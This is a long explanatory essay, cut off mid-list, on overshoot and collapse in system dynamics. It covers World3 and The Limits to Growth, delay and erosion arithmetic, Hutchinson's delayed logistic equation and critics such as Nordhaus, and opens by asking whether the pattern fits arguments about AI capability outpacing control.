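# Overshoot and Collapse as a Pattern for AI Catastrophe Arguments

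## The Limits to Growth and the World3 model

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues used a computer model of the world economy to argue that population and industry were on course to grow past what the planet can support, and then to fall steeply. Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe describe a similar pattern, in which AI systems gain abilities faster than anyone learns to control them. Can the pattern from the 1972 model also describe how AI could go wrong?

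In the pattern called overshoot and collapse, a system unintentionally goes past a limit, then declines steeply to a level lower than it could otherwise have sustained. Fast growth, a limit and a late response produce the overshoot, and damage to the limit itself turns the overshoot into a collapse. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, belongs to system dynamics, a field that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to model change over time. The field has a small vocabulary, and household examples can illustrate most of it.

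### Stocks, flows and loops

Donella Meadows later wrote a primer on the subject, and its chapter *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2009) starts with a room on a cold day. The room's temperature is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. It changes through two flows, heat coming in from the furnace and heat leaking out through the walls. Each flow also depends on the temperature, and this circular dependence is called a feedback loop. When the room gets colder than the thermostat setting, the furnace comes on and runs until the room has warmed up. This is a balancing loop, one that pushes a stock toward a goal. The leak is also a balancing loop, with the outdoor temperature as its goal, since the room loses heat faster when it is warmer.

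In Donella Meadows's simulation of a heated room, the thermostat is set to 18°C, but the room settles slightly below that because heat keeps escaping while the furnace replaces the heat already lost. Meadows concludes that the information in a feedback loop can affect only future behaviour, not the behaviour that produced it, so there is always some delay in responding. She then simulates the same room on a very cold night in a leaky house. The furnace runs at full power, but the room cools until the weather warms. The same feedback loops are at work, but the leak has become the stronger one, a change she calls a shift in dominance.

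Unlike the two loops in the house, the loop in a savings account feeds on itself. Meadows and colleagues give the example of $100 at 7 percent interest. The bank adds $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and more than $8 in the third, since each payment increases the balance on which the next is calculated. This is a reinforcing loop, and it produces exponential growth. The money doubles in about ten years, since the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The 1972 book uses the engineers' older terms, positive feedback for reinforcing loops and negative feedback for balancing ones, and neither term implies that the result is good or bad.

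A population has a reinforcing feedback loop, births, and a balancing one, deaths. In 2007 the world had roughly 21 births and 9 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so births dominated. If those rates held, the population would more than double within 60 years. It would shrink if the birth rate stayed the same but deaths rose to 30 per 1,000.

### How the study came about

According to Brian Hayes's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), Forrester worked on automatic control systems and built the largest digital computer of its time before moving to MIT's school of management in 1956. There he began to treat companies as feedback systems. He explained their waves of hiring and layoffs as overshoot, caused by managers reacting too late or too vigorously to changes in sales and inventory.

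The Club of Rome, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials that first met in 1968, invited Forrester to do something similar for the whole planet. Its founders were Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, and Alexander King, a British scientist who worked in international science policy. They wanted a model that joined population, economy, resources and environment. According to the Club's account of its own origins, *A seed planted for the planet* (2026), the first systems analyst they approached failed to deliver anything workable, so they invited Forrester to a meeting in Bern in 1970. He sketched a world model on the flight home and within weeks had a working prototype, World2.

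Forrester continued working on that model alone and published it in 1971. The club's project went to his former student Dennis Meadows, then a young assistant professor, who led a team of 17 at MIT on a grant from the Volkswagen Foundation. The team built its own version, World3. *The Limits to Growth*, the book based on it, has sold 10 million copies, according to Hayes. Its authors recalibrated World3 in 1992 and added two variables in 2004 (Herrington 2022, *The Limits to Growth model*), but left its structure largely unchanged.

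### What the model contains

World3 simulates the years from 1900 to 2100 and has five sectors. Each sector has at least one main stock, with flows that fill and drain it.

| Sector | Main stock | What adds to it | What takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People | Births | Deaths |
| Agriculture | Cultivated land | Clearing of new land | Erosion, towns, industry |
| Industry | Factories and machines ("industrial capital") | Investment | Wear and obsolescence |
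| Resources | Nonrenewable ores and fuels | Nothing | Extraction |
| Pollution | Long-lived pollutants | Emissions | Natural absorption |

Industry links most of these. Its output includes consumer goods, new factories, tractors and fertilizer for farms, hospitals and schools, and equipment for extracting resources. Food per person and health services affect the death rate. As people grow richer they want fewer children, though in the model this takes about a generation to show. Farms and factories pollute, and pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Every unit of industrial output also uses up some of the resource stock, and as the stock shrinks, extracting the same amount takes more capital. This rising need for capital causes most of the decline in the run described below.

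On the computer, every stock follows the same piece of bookkeeping, repeated at each time step:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

The program calculates new flows from the new levels, then new levels from those flows, and repeats this until the simulation reaches 2100. Hayes translated the original code line by line and counted about 150 equations, of which 12 are for levels and 21 for rates of flow. The rest carry information from one part of the model to another. He found most of the complexity in these equations and in more than 400 constants and table entries. Bookkeeping rules don't determine them, so the modelers had to make choices. Life expectancy, for instance, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The team multiplied the four effects and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. They could have added the effects instead, and Hayes points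 out that this can give dramatically different results.

Meadows and colleagues acknowledge that some of the numbers were guesses. For example, they had almost no global data on how pollution affects lifespan. They drew several plausible curves, checked that the choice among them did not change the model's general behaviour, and settled on one in which a tenfold rise in pollution has almost no effect on lifespan and a hundredfold rise shortens it greatly.

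By design, World3 has no countries, no separate rich and poor, no war and no corruption, and it lumps all nonrenewable resources into one. The simulated people do their best to solve whatever problems they perceive. *Limits to Growth* concludes that the model is, if anything, too optimistic. That is fair for war and corruption, but a model without politics also has no governments that decide to limit growth in time. The modelers have to add restraint by hand, as in a scenario where all couples choose from 2002 to have no more than two children.

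### The reference run

*Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) begins with a run that uses the model's ordinary numbers and no unusual policies. Nobody in this simulated world makes a special effort to save resources or cut pollution beyond what brings an immediate benefit. In 1972 the team called the equivalent run the "standard run", and many readers took it more seriously than the scenarios that followed, so in 2004 they called it just "a reference point".

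The simulated world does well for a century. Between 1900 and 2000, population rises from 1.6 billion to 6 billion, industrial output grows almost 30-fold, and consumer goods per person grow nearly eightfold, while using only about 30 percent of the original stock of nonrenewable resources. *Limits to Growth* remarks that this world looks very successful if you cover the right half of the graph. Pollution is rising and food per person has stopped improving, but not much else seems wrong.

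In 2000, the simulated world has enough resources left to last 60 years at that year's rate of use. By 2020, it has enough for 30 years at the new, higher rate. Because its population and industry are growing, it uses nearly as many resources in those two decades as in the entire previous century. The book gives two figures for the growth in industrial output over the period, 10 percent in one passage and 30 percent in another. The resource figures fit 30 percent better, because annual use has to rise by roughly a quarter for a 60-year supply to become a 30-year supply in 20 years.

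A shortage of capital then drives the decline. The remaining resources are harder to find, extract and refine, so the simulated economy puts more of its investment into extraction and has less for farms and new factories. Around 2020, investment in industry no longer keeps up with wear and tear. Spending less on extraction would not help, because a shortage of fuel and materials would shrink industry even faster. Maintenance slips and industrial output falls, followed by services and agriculture. Farming suffers most, because overuse has already degraded the soil and only fertilizer, pesticides and irrigation equipment are keeping harvests up.

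Population goes on growing for a few years after that because so many people are young and family habits change slowly. It peaks about 2030 at a little over 7 billion, then falls as hunger and failing health services raise the death rate. Life expectancy, which was 80 years in 2010, also falls. Researchers including Turner (2008) and Herrington have since compared runs of World3 with real data.

### A mode of behaviour or a forecast?

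Meadows, Randers and Meadows write that the reference run is not a prediction, and that they do not think it the most likely outcome. They use World3 to study what they call behaviour modes, meaning whether a quantity tends to grow, level off, oscillate or collapse. They compare this to throwing a ball straight up. Anyone can predict that the ball will slow, turn and come down faster and faster, and that it will not go into orbit, but predicting how high it will rise or where it will land requires knowing about the ball, the wind and the force of the throw. For the 1972 book, the team left the vertical scales off the graphs. Dennis Meadows told the podcaster Nate Hagens (2022) that the computer also printed all the dates, and that the team blotted them out.

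World3's numbers are doubtful, but *The Limits to Growth* argues that the structure of the model's feedback loops matters more than the quantities in them. To test this, the 1972 study doubled the world's resources and ran the model again. Growth still ended in collapse, this time because pollution overwhelmed the environment's capacity to absorb it, and a few more years of exponential growth used up the extra resources as well. In the 2004 version of the experiment, industry has about 20 more years before pollution cuts into harvests, according to *A Synopsis* of the update, by Meadows, Randers and Meadows. The extra resources change the cause and date of the collapse, but the model still overshoots and collapses.

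This is decent evidence about the model. Whether it is evidence about the world depends on whether the real economy has the same loops, and changing one number inside World3 cannot settle that. In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, Donella Meadows asks whether a scenario's driving factors will unfold as the modeller supposes, and whether the system would react as the scenario shows if they did. She says nobody can answer the first question factually beforehand, and she considers the second more scientific. The World3 team bases its claim on the second.

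Hayes thinks *The Limits to Growth* does much more than describe a behaviour mode. It contains disclaimers, he writes, but is full of blunt statements about the future. He has a point. The 1972 conclusions call a sudden and uncontrollable decline "the most probable result" if growth trends continue unchanged. The 2004 update says that without a profound correction soon, a crash of some sort is "certain" within the lifetimes of many people then alive. Forrester also went further than a behaviour mode can easily justify when he told a congressional committee that governments should curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth.

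World3 is best read as supporting a conditional prediction that the system will overshoot if the loops, the limits and people's habits stay as they were. People can change their habits, and the authors said they hoped to be engaged in "self-defeating prophecy". The conditional prediction could still be wrong, so critics can reasonably question it.

Dennis Meadows also conceded to Hagens that the team's analysis went only as far as the peak and did not cover the collapse after it. He said the team did not think it had anything to say about the forces that drive a decline, which are very different from those that drive growth. The plots still ran to 2100, and he supposes the falling curves attracted the most attention.

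### Infinity In, Infinity Out

The update also contains a run in which nothing collapses. This run removes all the physical limits in World3 by assuming a technology with unlimited potential, no cost, no errors and almost immediate effect. Any improvement spreads through all the world's factories and equipment in two years.

By 2080 this simulated economy produces 30 times as much industrial output and 6 times as much food as in 2000. It uses slightly less of its nonrenewable resources each year than it did in 2000 and emits one-eighth of the pollution. Population levels off at almost 9 billion and then drifts down, because everyone has become rich enough to want smaller families. Industrial growth finally stops for lack of workers, since there is 40 times as much capital as in 2000 but only 1.5 times as many people. Limits to Growth adds that even that limit could be removed by assuming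 that labour's capacity to use capital rises exponentially and fast enough.

The World3 modelers named this run Infinity In, Infinity Out, after the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", and they do not consider it realistic. Vehicles, buildings and machines last for years or decades, and the modelers see no sign of the world economy replacing them nearly as fast as the run assumes. They included the run to show how the model treats growth. In World3, population growth slows as people get richer and have fewer children, but capital growth has no similar built-in limit. The modelers defend this on the ground that the richest people and nations rarely seem to lose interest in getting richer. The model therefore assumes the same unlimited appetite for growth in the run that collapses and in this one, which ends in abundance.

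Growth by itself, then, does not make World3 collapse. We cannot tell from this run alone whether the limits, the costs or the delays mattered most, because free and instant technology removes all three. For the pattern to apply to AI, there must be a limit that AI could overshoot as well as rapid growth in what AI systems can do.

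## Why some systems overshoot and some of those collapse

*Limits to Growth* gives three conditions for overshoot: growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in how people notice the limit and respond to it. Most of the book's examples are small and familiar. Fishing fleets expand because recent catches were good, although good catches are a poor guide to how fast the remaining fish will breed. Builders put up too many flats because they go by current prices, but the flats reach the market two or three years later. Most overshoots do little harm, and people learn to avoid the painful ones, for instance by testing the shower with a hand before stepping in.

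The description of the three conditions as "necessary and sufficient" to produce an overshoot is not quite right. A system can overshoot without all three, and having all three does not guarantee an overshoot. Much depends on how long the delay is compared with how fast the load is growing, and fairly simple mathematics makes that exact.

### Four ways to approach a limit

*Limits to Growth* describes four patterns that a growing population or economy can follow as it nears a limit. The pattern depends on where the limit is, how quickly people receive warnings and act on them, and whether overuse lowers the limit.

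| Pattern | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken growth | The limit is far away, or rises faster than the load | A few goats on a large island |
| Smooth levelling | Signals are prompt and accurate and the response is quick, or people choose to stop well below the limit | A driver braking for a red light |
| Overshoot and oscillation | Signals or responses come late, but the limit recovers from overuse | Sawmills in New England |
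| Overshoot and collapse | Signals or responses come late, and overuse does lasting damage to the limit | Overgrazed land that turns to desert |

Several times in New England's history, people built more sawmills than the region's forests could supply. The good timber ran out, the mills closed, and people began overbuilding again only after the trees had grown back, decades later. Norway's coastal fishery went through a similar cycle, and the government bought up boats until the fish recovered. Both cycles brought hard years for anyone who depended on the timber or the fish. Swings like these, in which the resource recovers, usually get smaller over time and settle within the limit.

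The authors think the world economy is already above its sustainable limits, so it can no longer grow without interruption or level off smoothly. They therefore ask whether it will oscillate or collapse.

### Where delays come from

A driver who sees a red light can normally stop in time. But the car may roll past if the windscreen is fogged and a passenger has to call out the lights, if the passenger lies, if the driver refuses to believe the passenger, or if the brakes take two minutes to work. Societies have similar problems, and the delays add up. Someone has to detect the harm, enough people have to agree that it is real and what to do about it, and then the remedy needs time to work.

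*Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel by Meadows, Meadows and Randers, uses the ozone layer as an example. By the early 1970s the world was making a million tons a year of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A CFC molecule takes about 15 years to rise to the stratosphere, where its chlorine destroys the ozone that screens out harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists published the first warnings in 1974. The first official international meeting, in 1985, produced no agreement, but 36 nations signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, promising to halve production by 1998. Ninety-two nations agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000.

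It took 13 years to get from the first scientific papers on ozone depletion to a treaty, and the sequel projected another 13 before countries had fully carried it out. The sequel also projected that the chlorine already in the stratosphere would stay there for more than a century. It called this an overshoot and left open whether it would become a collapse, since that depended on how well the ozone layer could repair itself.

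The last part of a delay, between action and result, is easy to forget. In 1972, Meadows and colleagues simulated what would happen if the world started cutting its use of the pesticide DDT in 1970 and stopped completely in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than 10 years after the cuts began and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. They concluded that a society that waits to see harm before it acts will probably see the harm get much worse before it gets better. Young populations have a similar momentum, as in the reference run. In another example from the 2004 book, couples worldwide have about two children each from 2010 on, but the population keeps growing until 2060.

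### What a delay costs

*The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), contains a riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond on day 30. The lily covers only about 3 percent of the pond on day 25 and half of it on day 29, so an owner who waits until day 29 has one day left to save the pond.

The same arithmetic gives the size of an overshoot. Suppose that a load doubles every *d* years and passes its limit, and that nothing slows it until *T* years later. By then it has grown to

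2^(T/d) times the limit.

A delay of one doubling time takes the load to twice the limit, and a delay of three doubling times takes it to eight times the limit. For example, around 1970 world industrial output was growing at about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. If emissions of some pollutant had grown at the same rate and had taken 15 years to cause visible harm, they would have been about 2.8 times the safe level when the harm appeared. If governments had then needed another 13 years to act, emissions would have reached about 7 times the safe level.

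Because *d* is in the exponent, overshoot rises more than proportionally with the growth rate. If emissions doubled every five years instead of every ten, the same 28-year delay would take them to almost 50 times the safe level. Overshoot depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time, so a load that doubles every few months, as some measures of AI capability do, can overshoot far during a delay that would be harmless in forestry.

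It helps surprisingly little to have a larger limit. Meadows and colleagues showed this for minerals, with a formula for how long a stock lasts when people use more of it every year. If people use *u* tons this year and their use grows at a rate *r*, then after *t* years they will have used a total of u(e^(rt) − 1)/r tons. Setting this total equal to the stock and solving for *t* gives what the 1972 book calls the exponential index:

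years until the stock runs out = ln(rs + 1)/r

Here *s* is the number of years the stock would last if use stayed at its current level. For chromium, *s* was 420 years, but use was growing at 2.6 percent a year, so the stock would last 95 years. Five times as much chromium would last 154 years. For known coal reserves, *s* was 2,300 years, but with use growing at 4.1 percent a year they would last 111 years, and five times as much coal would last only 150.

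When use grows exponentially, the time it takes to exhaust a stock grows only logarithmically with the stock's size. Doubling a large stock adds about one more doubling time of use, which is 27 years for chromium. The same is true of a limit on a yearly flow, such as the amount of pollution a river can absorb. Making that limit ten times higher postpones the crossing by a little over three doubling times.

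The formula assumes that people use more every year until the last ton is gone, which nobody expects. Meadows and colleagues therefore also ran a more detailed model, in which chromium becomes more expensive as it runs short and users economize or switch to other metals. In that model chromium lasts 125 years, and doubling the reserves adds only 20 years. The two calculations give quite different dates, but in both a larger stock delays depletion only slightly.

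### A population that reacts to the past

In the 2^(T/d) rule, nothing happens until the load has crossed the limit, and then something stops it all at once. Real populations usually slow down gradually as they become crowded. The standard equation for this, which Pierre Verhulst proposed in 1838, is the logistic equation:

N′(t) = r N(t) [1 − N(t)/K]

N is the population, N′ is how fast it is changing, *r* is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the limit. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. A population that starts below the limit never passes it.

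Baker and Röst (2019), in *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology*, describe how the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson changed the equation in 1948. In water fleas, the fertility of females depends on how crowded they have been in the past as well as on how crowded they are now. Hutchinson therefore made growth depend on the population at an earlier time, with a delay τ:

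N′(t) = r N(t) [1 − N(t − τ)/K]

The population's behavior depends on one number, *r* multiplied by τ. A population growing at rate *r* doubles every 0.69/*r* years, so dividing this number by 0.69 gives τ in doubling times.

| r × τ | Delay in doubling times | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/e (0.37) | Less than about 0.5 | Rises smoothly to the limit |
| 1/e to π/2 (0.37 to 1.57) | About 0.5 to 2.3 | Oscillates around the limit and settles |
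| Above π/2 (1.57) | More than about 2.3 | Goes on cycling |

The boundaries follow from how the population behaves close to its limit. Let *x* be the population's distance from the limit, and measure time in units of the delay. The equation is then approximately x′(t) = −a x(t − 1), where *a* is *r* times τ. Substituting solutions of the form e^(λt) gives λe^λ = −a. For real λ, the left side is never lower than −1/e, so if *a* is larger than 1/e, no real λ works and the population swings around the limit. The swings shrink as long as *a* is below π/2. At π/2 they stop shrinking, and each one takes four times as long as the delay.

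This calculation only covers populations that are already near the limit. Proving that the others also settle took much longer. In 1955, E. M. Wright showed that every solution of the equation settles if *a* is at most 1.5, and that some never do if *a* is above π/2. He conjectured that every solution also settles when *a* is between those values. According to *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025), the problem stayed open for more than 60 years, and one partial result took 78 days of computer time. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) covered the last remaining range of *a*, which was about 0.0002 wide.

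In Hutchinson's delayed logistic equation, the population stops growing when the bracket reaches zero, exactly one delay after the population crosses the limit. Until then it grows more slowly than it would with unlimited room, so its peak can never exceed 2^(τ/d) times the limit, which is the estimate from the cruder 2^(T/d) rule. The peak can be much lower, because growth starts to slow long before the crossing. For example, a delay of half a doubling time causes no overshoot in the equation, although the rule gives a peak 40 percent above the limit.

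Biologists' main objection to Hutchinson's equation, as Baker and Röst report, is that it has no separate terms for births and deaths and that Hutchinson put in the delay without deriving it from any biological process. The ecologist Robert May fitted the equation to laboratory data on blowflies, but his parameters did not correspond to anything measurable in a blowfly. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) adds that Hutchinson did not model the food supply explicitly. So the exact boundaries in the table should not be applied to fish or factories. The equation still isolates the effect of acting on old information and shows that this effect depends on the delay multiplied by the growth rate.

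### Are the three conditions necessary and sufficient?

Hutchinson's equation has growth, a limit and a delay, but it produces no overshoot if the delay is short enough, so the three conditions are not sufficient as stated. The Limits to Growth acknowledged this in 1972, saying that delays have serious effects only if the system "is undergoing rapid changes", just as a short reaction time is harmless when driving slowly. The 2004 book repeats that delays are manageable if the system is slow enough to get the signal and respond before it reaches the limit. The sentence about "necessary and sufficient" conditions omits that qualification.

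An early warning also makes a longer response time safe. If people start to respond when the load is at half the limit, they have one doubling time to finish, and if they start at an eighth of the limit, they have three. This is one reason *Limits to Growth* puts so much weight on looking ahead.

Whether a system overshoots also depends on where the delay is. Baker and Röst modelled cells on a grid, where a dividing cell takes a fixed time to finish and then tries to put a daughter cell in a neighbouring space. If the space is full, the attempt fails. A delay of any length slows growth, but the number of cells never exceeds the number of spaces, because the limit takes effect as soon as a new cell needs room. Baker and Röst also describe an earlier equation with a delay in the growth term, which cannot sustain cycles, although a long enough delay drives the population to extinction.

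This is consistent with *Limits to Growth*, whose third condition is about delays in people's perceptions and responses. To cause overshoot, a delay has to come between the limit and whatever is supposed to restrain growth, so a slow process somewhere in a system is not evidence of overshoot.

The claim that all three conditions are necessary has a different weakness, which is that a system can overshoot without growing if its limit falls. If a town draws 80 units of water a year from a source that can supply 100, and a long drought cuts the supply to 60, the town is past its limit even though it has not grown. Similarly, in the book's own example of a car sliding past a stop sign on an icy road, the driver need not be speeding up, because the ice has increased the distance the car needs to stop.

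The first condition could cover a sudden drought, since it includes "rapid change" as well as growth. But a slow decline in the water supply would also cause overshoot if the town were slow enough to notice it. Overshoot therefore requires growth in the load as a share of the limit, not necessarily in the load itself. If a load rises by 3 percent a year while its limit shrinks by 4 percent, the ratio of load to limit rises by about 7 percent a year and doubles in about ten years. The 2^(T/d) rule applies to that ratio.

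Some delay does seem necessary. If the town could cut its use the moment the supply fell, it would never exceed the limit. With both corrections, the claim becomes that a system overshoots when the load is catching up with the limit faster than people can detect this and stop it. This version is harder to find exceptions to than the three conditions.

### How erosion turns overshoot into collapse

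The Systems Thinker's *Scenarios of the Future*, a review of the 2004 book, uses drinking to illustrate collapse. Many young adults learn how much alcohol their bodies can process by drinking too much a few times, and they recover. Someone who drinks enough to damage the liver may never again be able to process as much as before. The excess has lowered the limit, which *Limits to Growth* calls erosion.

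The book's main example is grassland. When buffalo or antelope graze on healthy grass, the remaining stems and roots draw more water and nutrients from the soil and send up new growth. Predators, disease and seasonal migration keep the number of animals down. If people remove the predators, block the migration or overstock the land, the animals can eat the grass down to its roots. With less grass to cover it, soil blows or washes away. Less grass can then grow, which exposes more soil, and the range may eventually become a desert. Meadows and colleagues had mentioned in 1972 that deer and goats overgraze when they have no natural enemies.

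This is a reinforcing loop, like the savings account, but it runs downward. In a healthy grassland, the loop has no effect until grazing gets heavy enough. Many of these systems also have thresholds. Soil can get thinner for years without affecting the harvest, but once it is shallower than the crop's roots, a little more erosion does great damage. A farmer who watches only the harvest gets no warning.

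World3 contains several loops of this sort:

- Hungry people farm the land harder and put less into maintaining the soil. They get more food for a while, but the soil becomes less fertile and harvests fall further.
- When a crisis such as pollution or a shortage of resources needs urgent investment, the simulated economy puts off maintaining its factories. The factories decline, so there is even less output for maintenance the next year.
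- In a weakening economy, spending on family planning falls and birth rates rise, so each person's share of services shrinks again.
- High levels of pollution damage the natural processes that absorb pollution, so it builds up faster.

World3's designers had little evidence for the pollution loop when they built the model. They were thinking of cases such as pesticides killing the organisms that clean up waste in water. More examples have turned up since. Carbon monoxide uses up hydroxyl radicals in the air, which would otherwise destroy methane, a greenhouse gas. Soils normally bind toxic metals but release them when the soil becomes acidic, so decades of accumulated metal can wash out quickly.

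The authors think social order can erode as well, although World3 does not include this. In their example, a country's elite lets inequality grow, the middle classes protest, and the government responds with force. Repression isolates the elite further and makes large inequalities seem more acceptable to it, so inequality grows again, and the cycle may end in revolution or breakdown. This is plausible, but the authors offer no data for it and concede that erosion of any kind is hard to quantify. Erosion comes from several forces acting together, appears only under stress, and is hard to stop by the time people notice it.

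They are more confident that any system with a dormant erosion process can collapse under enough stress. That is reasonable, but predicting that a particular system will collapse requires knowing how much damage a given overload does and how quickly the system repairs it.

### A worked example

A small calculation can show the delay and the erosion working together. Suppose the limit is 100 and the load starts at 12.5, then doubles to 25 and again to 50. From then on, whoever controls the load has information that is two steps old. If the load two steps earlier was below the current limit, the load doubles at the next step, and otherwise it halves.

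In one version the limit stays at 100. In the other, whenever the load exceeds the limit, the limit falls by 10 percent of the excess before the next step and never recovers. The table gives the limit at the start of each step, rounded to one decimal place.

| Step | Load with a fixed limit of 100 | Load with an eroding limit | Eroding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
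| 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 59 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 44.9 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 39.4 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 | 38.3 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 38.3 |
| 11 | 25 | 6.25 | 38.3 |
| 12 | 50 | 12.5 | 38.3 |
| 13 | 100 | 25 | 38.3 |
| 14 | 200 | 50 | 38.3 |
| 15 | 400 | 100 | 37.2 |
| 16 | 200 | 200 | 30.9 |
| 17 | 100 | 100 | 14.0 |
| 18 | 50 | 50 | 5.4 |
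| 19 | 25 | 25 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

With a fixed limit, the load reaches 100 at step 3 and keeps doubling for two more steps, because the people in charge are still looking at the low figures from steps 1 and 2. It peaks at 400, as the 2^(T/d) rule gives for a delay of two doubling times. It then falls to 12.5 and starts again, and the cycle takes ten steps.

The delay alone causes this overshoot. If the information were one step old, the load would peak at 200. If it were up to date, the load would never go above 100, and with no overload there would be no erosion. (That depends slightly on the starting number. A load that started at 15 would reach 120 before it halved, since checking only once per step is itself a short delay.)

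For the first ten steps, the load is the same whether the limit is fixed or eroding, so the load alone doesn't reveal the erosion until step 11. By then the limit has fallen from 100 to about 38. At step 8 the load is down to 50, which would be safe under a fixed limit but is still above the eroded one and causes further damage.

In the second cycle the load peaks at 200, half the first peak, but the limit has fallen so far that the overload is worse. The limit reaches zero at step 20. After that any load exceeds it, so the load halves at every step.

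The outcome depends on how much damage each overload does and whether the damage heals, which is the difference between New England's forests and an overgrazed range. If each overload lowered the limit by 5 percent of the excess instead of 10, the limit would be about 72 after the first cycle and 37 after the second, so it would still decline, but more slowly. If the limit instead regained 20 points in every step when the load was below it, it would be back at 100 before the next overload, and the load would cycle exactly as it does with a fixed limit.

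All these numbers are invented, and the rule is much cruder than any real economy because the load can only double or halve. That is why the cycles in the fixed version never die down, whereas they would in Hutchinson's equation with a moderate delay.

### Collapse without overshoot damage

An overshoot can end badly even without erosion. *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae*, a paper about population models with extremely low minima, gives a formula for the lowest point of the cycles in Hutchinson's equation. If the growth rate times the delay is 2.5, a delay of about 3.6 doubling times, the population falls to less than a thousandth of the limit. If the product is 3, it falls below a millionth.

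In the equation the population always recovers, because a fraction of an animal can still reproduce. In a real habitat with room for 1,000 animals, a fall to a thousandth of the limit would leave one animal, and the species would be gone even though its habitat was undamaged. *Limits to Growth* says oscillations "are not usually fatal to a system". That is fair for moderate delays, but a long enough delay can kill a population without any erosion of the limit.

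Some models collapse whatever anyone does. In *On the Confounding of Overshoot and Collapse Predictions by Economic Dynamics*, Lofdahl simulates a population that lives on a stock of food that is never replenished. The population grows until the food runs out, then drops to zero. Adding food raises the peak and delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Lofdahl accepts the objections that the collapse is "dialed in" and that the model is unrealistic because most food grows back.

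World3's stock of ores and fuels works the same way, so any use brings its exhaustion closer. The run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution crisis, is better evidence for the theory. The simulated environment can absorb pollution if there is not too much of it, so the collapse comes from polluting too fast for too long, as the theory requires.

*Limits to Growth* lists the assumptions that readers who disagree with it should contest: people want growth, and it tends to be exponential; the planet's resources and its capacity to absorb waste are limited; signals about the limits arrive late and distorted; and overuse wears the limits down, sometimes past a point of no return. Anyone can check the records of growth and delays. Limits and erosion are harder to measure before the damage is done, so a critic and a defender of World3 can look at the same century of growth and disagree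 about what comes next.

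## How World3's collapse has stood up to critics and data

Critics attacked the world models almost as soon as they appeared. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, began in 1973 with "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", a paper on Forrester's World2. The model had 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships, and Nordhaus complained that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies".

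Nordhaus's main example was the birth rate. In an interview with the journalist Willem Oltmans, published in *On Growth* (1974), he said Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, when almost every study had found the opposite. He said that correcting only that assumption gives completely different results.

Forrester replied that Nordhaus had misread the model. World2's birth rate depends on food, crowding and pollution as well as on material living standards. Nordhaus had varied only living standards, then compared the result with figures from countries where the other factors had changed too. When Forrester ran the whole model, its birth rates changed with income roughly as the real ones had. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, gives this account in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). He adds that Forrester's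 reply appeared in a much less known journal than Nordhaus's critique, and that few people read it.

I think Forrester won that exchange, and the criticism has even less force against World3, where richer people want fewer children. In one run for the 1972 book, the team set births equal to deaths from 1975, so the population stayed constant. Industry still kept growing, used up the resources and collapsed.

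Nordhaus's broader complaint about data holds up better. Both teams chose their constants with historical figures in mind, but they did not estimate the relationships statistically. Hayes, in American Scientist, points out that nobody on the World3 team statistically analyzed the errors in the model's inputs, whereas climate scientists put great effort into checking their data and quantifying the uncertainty. Bardi answers that Newton did not find the law of gravitation by fitting curves to data either. But astronomers could test Newton's law against planetary orbits, which is not yet possible for World3's projections of the economy in 2050.

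### Technology that keeps improving

Hayes considers *Models of Doom* (1973) the most careful rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*. H. S. D. Cole and three colleagues edited it at the University of Sussex. One of the Sussex group's objections was that technology and resources can grow exponentially too. The 1972 *Limits* team had tested larger resources, but only as a one-time increase, such as a doubled stock.

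Chromium use was growing at 2.6 percent a year. If manufacturers also learned to make the same goods with 3 percent less chromium every year, total use would fall by 0.4 percent a year. Even if this went on forever, all the chromium they ever used would add up to only 250 times the first year's use. The known stock is 420 times the first year's use, so it would never run out.

The improvement would be hard to sustain. After a century, manufacturers would have to make each product with about 5 percent of the chromium they used at the start, which may not be possible.

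Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, did a similar calculation for a whole economy. He kept the amount of land fixed, let the use of natural resources shrink every year, and asked how fast technology has to improve for output per person to keep growing. The condition is

h > (1 − a − b)n + cm

Here *h* is the yearly growth in how much the economy produces from the same inputs, *n* is population growth, and *m* is the rate at which resource use shrinks. The shares of labour, capital and resources in output are *a*, *b* and *c*, which Nordhaus put at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and resource use shrinks by 0.5 percent, *h* must exceed 0.25 percent a year. Historically, it has been about 1 to 2 percent in developed countries.

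In this model, living standards rise forever if *h* is slightly above the threshold and fall forever if it is slightly below. Nordhaus objects that World3 rules out ongoing technological change, so its designers had more or less decided the outcome in advance.

His own result depends on an equally strong assumption, which is that labour and capital can always replace natural resources. He is open about this. He lists four "lethal conditions" that lead to stagnation or decline in the absence of the right kind of technological change:

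- The economy needs a natural resource that has no substitute.
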